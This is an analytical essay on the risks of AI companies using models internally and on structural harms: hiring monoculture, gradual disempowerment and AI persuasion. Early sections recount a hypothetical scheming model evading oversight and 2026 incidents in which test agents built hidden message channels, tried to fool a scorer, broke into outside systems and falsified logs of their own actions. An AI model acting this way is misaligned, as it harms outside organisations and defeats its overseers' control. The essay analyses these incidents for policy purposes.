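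Stix and colleagues admit that the evidence was thin. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and spent much of that time testing it. It finished a speech system called Voice Engine in late 2022 but did not release it publicly until early 2024, and Stix and colleagues commend its caution. These cases show that models can stay inside a company for a long time, but they are not evidence that anyone was exploiting the delay.

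### Apollo's two scenarios

Loss of control through automated research is one of the scenarios that most worry Stix and colleagues. In this scenario, a company uses its best model to do part of the research on the next one, then uses that new model to help develop the one after it. Each generation arrives sooner, which leaves less time to check it.

A short calculation illustrates how much using a model internally could speed up AI research. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. By one estimate, it triples every year, so it grows by a factor of 3^t over t years. Suppose a model helps researchers enough to raise that growth to ninefold a year. Progress that used to take a year would then take t years, where 9^t = 3, so t = ½, or six months.

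The paper describes an increase in yearly efficiency gains from 3-fold to 9-fold as tripling the rate of progress. But yearly gains multiply, so this only doubles the speed. Research that went three times as fast would improve efficiency 27-fold a year and make what used to be a year's progress in four months. The example therefore uses a smaller speedup than a true tripling, but it is optimistic in assuming that nothing else holds the research back. Experiments also need computing power, and a company with a fixed number of chips cannot run them all sooner just because its models produce more ideas.

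Fast progress would be much more dangerous if a model were scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more resources and less supervision. Then ethics reviews and arguments among staff slow its work. Whenever the model covertly evades one of these obstacles and produces a good result, training rewards the evasion along with the result. Eventually, the model routinely seeks resources and avoids oversight, and by then it may be helping to train its successors.

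This scenario has many steps, and some of the later ones, such as a model secretly taking control of the company, have no precedent. The step about rewards has the most support. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model, it found that training had reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems, and that these attempts had become more common over the run.

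There is also evidence that companies have begun to hand over research to their models. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure is rough, because people still supervise this work and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. We also cannot tell from it whether research is speeding up by anything like the amount in Apollo's example, since the first quarter of the work a company hands over is probably the easiest.

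In Apollo's other scenario, the model follows instructions and the danger comes from the people who control it. A few executives might have a system far more capable than any outside the company. Outsiders might see no sign of this progress, because better software does not require new data centres. The company could then outcompete firms in almost any industry, faster than regulators could respond. In the extreme case, a small group might use the system to seize political power.

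This argument is most convincing about cooperation. A conventional coup needs many people, any of whom can refuse or reveal the plan, but conspirators who could give the work to AI systems would need fewer. The assumption of secrecy is weaker, because leading AI companies employ thousands of people and hire from one another, and Anthropic chose to publish its figures on automated research.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a system for scheming before using it internally and decide which staff can use it and for what purposes. A dedicated team would monitor internal use, and a board would oversee the decisions. The company would tell selected staff and government agencies what the system can do and how it is being controlled, and would plan with governments for emergencies.

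These are sensible measures against careless use. They would do less to prevent a concentration of power, because the leaders who might abuse the system would also have influence over the people overseeing it. Of these measures, only disclosure to a government clearly puts a check outside the company. Testing for scheming is Apollo's own speciality, and a scheming model that recognised such a test might pass it.

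### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July break-in to training runs that began in May. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work separately and without internet access. But they shared an internal service for installing software, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May.

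On July 4 the agents' heavy use of the service knocked it offline. The leaders who handled the problem did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Their staff closed the known security holes and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. By July 8 agents had found another way to use the service as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

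OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the new board by July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group.

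Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the hidden strings without doing the tasks. Some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. According to METR, this seems to have been the main motive for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

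The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the incident a case of a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". Thierer is partly right, since OpenAI had told the agents to hack a test target, but METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

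OpenAI ran these evaluations with weaker safeguards than its products have, to see what the models could do. According to its technical report, the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. This supports Apollo's guess about internal safeguards, at least for tests, where companies weaken safeguards on purpose. It is much weaker evidence about the models staff use for ordinary work.

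The internal model did most of the damage in the attack, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. So a model that had gone through the company's release process took part in the attack once it was running under test conditions.

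METR's counts are more reliable than any outsider's account of the causes. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the week from July 7 to July 13. They did not examine the company's safeguards or its response, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

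Anthropic started checking its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems across six runs. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incident was in April. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on July 23 and told the affected organisations on July 27.

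The rate was low, at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But companies run so many of these tests that a low rate still produces real victims, and Anthropic did not notice the earliest case for about three months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had been testing models from both companies, had its own incident the same week. It detected unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the problem within about an hour. AISI had run a single hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet, for a total of 19 actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools.

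Containment went wrong differently in each case. OpenAI's agents worked their way round its controls. At Anthropic, the testing environments supplied by an outside partner were misconfigured. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they wrongly believed this. Thierer's description fits this case better than OpenAI's. The British institute had deliberately switched on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, so its agents did not need to break out.

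### Testing as a source of exposure

All these incidents began inside evaluations of hacking ability, the kind of test that governments and companies had chosen as their main protection. This is partly because evaluators who want to know what a model can do at its best remove its safeguards, set very hard tasks, allow it plenty of computing power and give it a realistic environment. OpenAI found that the agents using the most reasoning effort were the main participants in its incident.

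METR's 2025 post advising companies to test models earlier did not discuss one drawback. If a company tests a model before any internal use, the model's first opportunity to do harm comes during the test. Skipping the tests would be worse, because the company would learn what the model could do only after its staff were relying on it. But a test with thousands of capable agents needs the same containment and constant monitoring that METR wanted for models in internal use.

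An earlier test would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages during training, on May 12. Monitoring partly worked, since one team saw the behaviour that month, but the people running the response in July did not know how serious it was. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and more computing power for monitoring models' reasoning. It also isolated the internal model's weights and delayed some training runs.

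Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these changes are enough. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigators to examine which safeguards were active in an incident like this, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Objections to rules on internal use

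A company has good reasons to keep an unreleased model secret. A report on what the model can do may reveal a research direction to competitors and show thieves what is worth stealing. METR accepts that transparency can conflict with security, and that secrecy gives some protection. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to withhold confidential reports from a few officials, who could at least ask why a company was using a model it had not tested.

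The burden of testing is a more difficult problem. Companies train many experimental models, and their staff may make modified versions that are hard to track. Requiring outside testing of every one would slow mostly harmless research. For this reason, Stix and colleagues limit their proposals to the most advanced general-purpose systems. OpenAI's internal model would probably have qualified, because it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

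METR's minimum, a test before widespread internal use, might not have covered OpenAI's model, because OpenAI has described the model's part in training runs and evaluations but has not reported that its staff were using it widely for their own work. A rule could avoid this gap by requiring monitoring whenever a large model can run code, and requiring the expensive outside tests only for models that a company uses for its own work.

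The word "deployment" is also ambiguous. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and concluded that, in most of them, "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. That reading might help an official who wanted to act, but it would help less in court, where a company could argue just as plausibly that a word associated with products does not apply to its own research.

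### What the law covers

| Law or bill | What brings a model under it | Effect on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing the model on the EU market | Mostly none |
| EU code of practice | The developer's decision to sign | Risk assessment and security during development |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | Safety plan must cover it; regular summaries go to the state |
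| China's 2023 measures | Offering a service to the public | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Over $100 million of computing, plus conditions on the company | Doubtful, and none during tests |

The EU AI Act attaches most of its duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Its preamble says these duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model which writes much of the code for a commercial successor is essential to a product. A company would reply that it is not, because the customer is buying the successor.

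Signatories to the EU's code of practice agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to protect the weights from theft. But their full safety report is due only when they place the model on the market, so a company that never did so would not have to write one.

California's SB 53 covers internal use most directly. Large developers must explain in their published safety plans how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk of a model getting around its oversight. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify in writing. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, as METR had recommended.

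SB 53 would not clearly have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to undermine their controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. METR found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI could therefore argue that the attack did not meet this definition.

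*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It lists AI that fully automates its own development among the problems California has yet to deal with.

China's Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years without the security assessment it would need for a public chatbot.

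Some American bills define deployment in a way that excludes internal use. U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, for example, defines it as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which includes rules for AI systems that help build their successors, would come closer to covering internal use.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the breach

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop or shut down their most powerful systems, and to report a covered incident within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a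 day.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, appears not to cover the breach involving OpenAI's internal model. It applies to companies that offer the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and OpenAI had not offered the model to anyone. The bill also covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside such a test.

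A determined official might get round both obstacles. OpenAI sells other systems of that size, and the released GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers arguably were not one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would have a strong case that ExploitGym qualified. The secretary can revise the bill's definitions of covered companies and technology every year, but not its definition of a covered incident.

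The bill may fit poorly because it was drafted before the incident became public. The draft is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI did. Its drafters were probably thinking about dangerous products already in use. The dates also count against the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

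Even with wider coverage, a shutdown order from the Department of Homeland Security would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until July 20, about a week after the main attack had wound down. Thierer makes a similar point about cyberattacks in general, and he also worries that companies would do only the legal minimum for safety. The requirement to maintain a working off switch is easier to defend, because OpenAI's own switch failed in September.

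By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress began in January and was drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

Congress would have a reason to keep some exemption for tests. Evaluators try to get models to resist shutdown in simulations, and if every success counted as an incident, companies would have an incentive to run fewer of these tests. The bill could instead exempt a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. Under that wording, the attack on Hugging Face would have lost the exemption when the agents first entered somebody else's computers.

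## Structural and societal harms

Investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to particular agents and to the company that ran them, but some harms have no such culprit. Even when every model involved passes its tests and every user acts sensibly, their combined decisions can leave people worse off.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this structural risk. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI's dangers into misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also ask how a technology changes people's incentives. One way to recognise a structural cause is to ask whether, if a single person or company had behaved better, the same pressures would have pushed somebody else into the same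 choice, leaving the danger about the same.

One historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one reading, the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which made a war more likely even though the trains ran exactly as intended. Historians still argue about this. A better-documented case is the 2018 death of a person hit by an Uber self-driving car. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors. A test of the car's vision would not have found that problem.

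The term "societal harm" describes who suffers rather than the cause, so a societal harm can have a direct cause. If a screening tool marks down women's applications, the fault is in the tool, and a tester can find it by comparing scores. If a publisher replaces a translator with a chatbot, one manager made that decision, but the lost job has a structural cause if the publisher would have preferred to keep the translator and could not match the prices of rivals who had already switched. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count the displacement of labour as a structural effect for this kind of reason. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that structural risk overlaps with misuse and accidents. Structural risk therefore works better as a description of causes than as a separate category of harms.

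An evaluator tests a model while everything around it stays the same. Suppose a test shows that a chatbot improves people's job applications. The first few applicants to use it gain an advantage, which disappears once everybody uses it. Some applicants may then stop practising their own writing. Employers who can no longer learn anything from a covering letter may stop reading them and buy screening software. An evaluator who repeated the original test would still get the same good score, because the chatbot has not changed.

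### Ten employers and one screening tool

Suppose ten employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants, and a qualified applicant applies to all ten. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the employers all use the same tool, and it always gives the same answer about the same person, the chance is 20 per cent.

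A tester would measure an error rate of 20 per cent whether ten organisations shared one screening tool or each used an independent one. The average qualified applicant to all ten would receive two wrongful rejections either way. But the shared tool would reject one qualified applicant in five all ten times and the rest never, while independent tools would spread the rejections around. Among a million qualified applicants, the shared tool would shut out 200,000 people, while independent tools would probably not shut out anyone.

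With k independent tools in the market, the chance of being rejected by all of them is 0.2^k. That is 4 per cent for two tools and about one in 3,000 for five, so even one competing supplier helps a lot. But tools with different names may not be independent. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that outcomes become more uniform when systems share components, and *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) warned that general-purpose models adapted for many different tasks could have this effect. If five vendors build on the same language model, their tools might reject mostly the same people.

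Researchers call this dependence on the same or similar algorithms algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that take turns hiring their favourite remaining candidate, using either their own ranking or one bought from a single vendor. If all the firms buy the ranking, they may hire weaker people than if they all rank for themselves, even if the vendor's ranking is more accurate than any one firm's. Separate rankings contain different information, so the firms are less likely to overlook the same good candidate. A test that compared the vendor's algorithm with one recruiter would favour the algorithm, and each firm would be right to prefer it if the others did not use it.

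### What one vendor's records contain

For years this research was mostly theoretical, because nobody outside the vendors could follow one applicant across several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model compares each applicant's results with those of the employer's current staff and decides whether to recommend the applicant. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

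Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were not recommended for any. The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average, so ten independent decisions at that rate would shut out about one applicant in 6,000 (0.418^10). This comparison is rough because some positions were much stricter than others. Bommasani and colleagues used a baseline that accounts for each position's rejection rate, and the share of applicants rejected for every position was still higher than chance for every number of applications. They also reanalysed an older experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and found that the rejections there looked independent.

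The same applicant could get similar results everywhere partly because pymetrics reused game scores for 330 days. The study did not measure whether the games predict performance at work, so some of the rejections may have been correct, and the 4 per cent is not an estimate of qualified people shut out. To check whether these applicants were unsuitable for every job, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But an applicant would need to try about 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

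*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* also found a direct harm that pooled testing had hidden. American regulators look for discrimination by comparing groups' selection rates, and a ratio below 0.8 can prompt scrutiny. Across all the applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of about 0.9, which passes. When each position was tested separately, 10.6 per cent showed an adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. A laboratory test can find this sort of bias if the tester runs it separately for each job.

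*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a serious objection to the ten-employer example. Firms hire the best candidate still available, so someone one firm rejects may get an offer from the next after stronger candidates have taken jobs elsewhere. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a model in which sharing an algorithm makes firms worse off but applicants better off on average.

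This objection is a good reason not to blame monoculture for unemployment in general, but excluding the same people each time is still unfair. Creel and Hellman, cited in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, consider it wrong even when the algorithm is accurate overall. The objection also assumes that employers work down a ranked list. But at pymetrics, the average position attracted 2,404 applications, and the software sorted them into "recommend" and "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues think employers were unlikely to look at the second group.

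### Losing influence without a dangerous model

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends structural reasoning to the whole of society. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through ordinary improvements in AI, without any system trying to seize power. Nobody has to intend this outcome, unlike a takeover by a few executives with a secret model.

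Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. They think people keep these systems that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, but that the systems' dependence on people matters more, though it is less visible. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. An economy that depends on people's work and spending has to provide much of what they want.

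If AI systems could do most work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would depend less on people. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to those that did not. Firms and students would stop investing in skills they expected machines to acquire, which would make it more likely that machines replaced workers. With less income going to workers, businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that profited from the change could also spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to protect the remaining jobs.

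Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably, perhaps on dividends or a basic income, but have little say in an economy that mostly serves AI operations. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

No evaluation of a single model would reveal this danger, because the argument does not depend on a model deceiving or disobeying anyone. Even a reliable model that does an accountant's job well would contribute to the process. Kulveit and colleagues state that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

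Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. Most writing on AI catastrophe assumes a decisive risk, a sudden event that kills everyone or ends humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse. In her scenario, these harms include manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption. The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* could instead end with a fast-growing economy, but both create the same problem for testing. Shevlane and colleagues designed their 2023 proposal for extreme risks, and every contribution to an accumulative catastrophe could be too small to count as one.

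The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on several steps that could fail separately. AI would have to replace people in nearly all mental work, instead of making them more productive as most earlier machines did. People's welfare would also have to depend heavily on their economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that other people's labour pays for those pensions, and that governments might be less responsive to voters once they no longer needed any workers. No country has been in that position, so there is no direct evidence either way.

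Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's scenario include only feedback that makes the danger worse. Both depict a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against technologies or redirected them. This is a little unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They argue that pressure on one institution weakens the others that might have resisted. This is a reason resistance might fail, but it doesn't show that it would.

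Events in 2026 partly support Jedlička, as politicians proposed measures ranging from audits to a complete pause in the development of advanced AI. But much of that activity followed a dramatic break-in, and gradual erosion might never produce an event as alarming. Jedlička instead expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives, much as a false rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

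### Are employers hiring fewer young people because of AI?

Economists can look for the early stages of the process that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, according to ratings produced with GPT-4.

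Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. That gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses.

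Young workers' employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, since dismissals did not increase. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them. Young workers' employment did not follow that pattern in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

If AI is reducing junior hiring, that is a good example of a structural harm. An employer saves money by giving routine work to a chatbot and hiring experienced people whom other firms have trained. If most employers do the same, there will be fewer experienced people to hire in ten years, and no single employer can prevent that by training more juniors. A laboratory test can show that a model does a junior's tasks well, but not whether employers will respond by hiring fewer juniors or, because the work has become cheaper, by selling more of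 it and hiring more.

The evidence that AI is the cause is suggestive at best, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. When they controlled for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell from about 18 percentage points to 9. Demand for graduates may have weakened for other reasons, or AI may be replacing the knowledge that universities teach, in which case 18 points is the right figure. Exposed occupations had also boomed in the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT was released. They have lost 30 points relative to other jobs since mid-2020, but 13 of those points only reverse the boom.

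The result is also much weaker in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In the ADP sample, it was 13.2 points over a comparable period.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, offer a different explanation. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely ones people can do from home, and working from home makes junior staff harder to supervise and slower to learn. Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In separate analyses, a large (two-standard-deviation) difference in exposure to either AI or home working predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors. When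 they analysed both together, the effect of home working remained, while that of AI shrank sharply, often to nothing measurable.

The timing fits their explanation. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. In a working paper, the economist Joshua Mask also blames remote work and finds no consistent negative effect in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

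Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by adding Lambert and Schindler's measure of home working to their own analysis, which reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They suspect that differences between the two datasets explain the disagreement. Payroll records are better evidence of who has a job than online profiles and advertisements are, but ADP's sample contains too many large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the gap was still growing in mid-2026, which a passing pandemic effect would not explain. But home working has lasted too, so the continued growth does little to rule it out as a cause.

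The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. Lambert and Schindler think that managers can learn to train juniors remotely, but that a decline caused by AI would need more drastic measures. Neither study offers much evidence on the larger claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which concerns the replacement of nearly all workers rather than a hiring slump among the youngest.

### Persuasion, in and out of the laboratory

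Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI will give states and companies much more influence over what people believe. Experiments can measure much more of this harm than of the effect on jobs. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, added very little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

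Later research compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run for the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The human persuaders were ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers offered cash prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues.

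AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. Debaters who practised against the AI that had beaten them improved slightly but still lost. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

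In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more on average, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more. This is strong evidence that the effect goes beyond survey answers.

The effect also faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

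These experiments measure the effect of a chatbot conversation on paid volunteers, who talked for a median of 14 minutes. The effect on an election also depends on how many voters would have such conversations without payment. If one voter in ten did, a lasting effect of 1.9 points would move average opinion across the electorate by about 0.2 points. Regular conversations might have a larger effect, and rival campaigns with equally good chatbots might cancel each other out. If so, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, power might pass to the companies that build the models, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for. Tests of a model's persuasiveness would not detect that shift.

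### Wider tests or other laws

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a 2023 paper led by Google DeepMind researchers, Laura Weidinger and colleagues argued that AI systems should be evaluated at three layers: the model's own capabilities, people's interactions with it, and its effects on the wider systems it becomes part of. The table applies these layers to three of the cases above.

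| Case | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening tool | Error rates for each group and each job | Whether recruiters ever overrule the tool | How many applicants get rejected everywhere |
| Persuasive chatbot | Number and accuracy of its claims | Change in opinion after a conversation | Effect on an election in which several campaigns use chatbots |
| Office assistant | Which tasks it completes | How much time it saves a worker | How many junior staff employers hire |

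This approach would have improved the tests of 2023, and the persuasion experiments show that evaluators can study human interaction rigorously. Volunteers can also take part in such studies before a model's release. Systemic effects are harder to test for, because most appear only after millions of people have used many different models. A test of GPT-5 alone could not detect the 19 per cent gap in young people's employment, for example. Regulators would also have no way to divide responsibility for the gap among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, let alone between them and the employers who chose to hire fewer people.

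Some systemic effects can be tested. Bommasani and colleagues measured one by running the same applicants through hundreds of a vendor's models. A regulator could require such a test without waiting for years of hiring data, but it would have to test a whole market's tools together, which no current testing scheme for general-purpose models does.

Model testers could instead look only for dangerous capabilities, leaving other risks to employment, competition and discrimination law. Shevlane and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan, which fits this approach. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also concludes that much of the response to a gradual loss of control has to come downstream, in how societies integrate AI and whether people's needs are met. Unlike model testers, officials who enforce these laws can also act against the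 employer or landlord who makes a decision.

This position is most convincing about bias, because discrimination law already covers hiring and has a way to measure unequal results for each job. But the pymetrics study shows weaknesses in the law. New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms but lets auditors use a vendor's data from several employers, which could hide the kind of bias that Bommasani and colleagues found. Employers also have discretion over whether the city's law applies to them, and compliance has been poor. A 2025 executive order put the American legal theory behind the 0.8 test under review. In Europe, the AI Act's strict duties for hiring tools were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, the National Law Review reported.

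Existing law offers much less to people whom a shared algorithm excludes for reasons unrelated to race or sex. Each of the ten employers made its own lawful decision, and no protected group suffered, so an applicant would have nobody to sue. Competition authorities might worry about a vendor with most of the market, but they usually ask about prices and choice, not whether customers make the same mistakes. Employment law has a similar gap, because it mainly protects people who have jobs, and the Stanford study found a decline among people whom employers never hired. Both cases would require new rules, and legislators would need measurements of the systemic effects to write them.

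### What the institutes did with their societal remit

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its institute and removed part of its societal remit, announcing that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The US Commerce Department made a similar change to the American institute in June, directing it to focus on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

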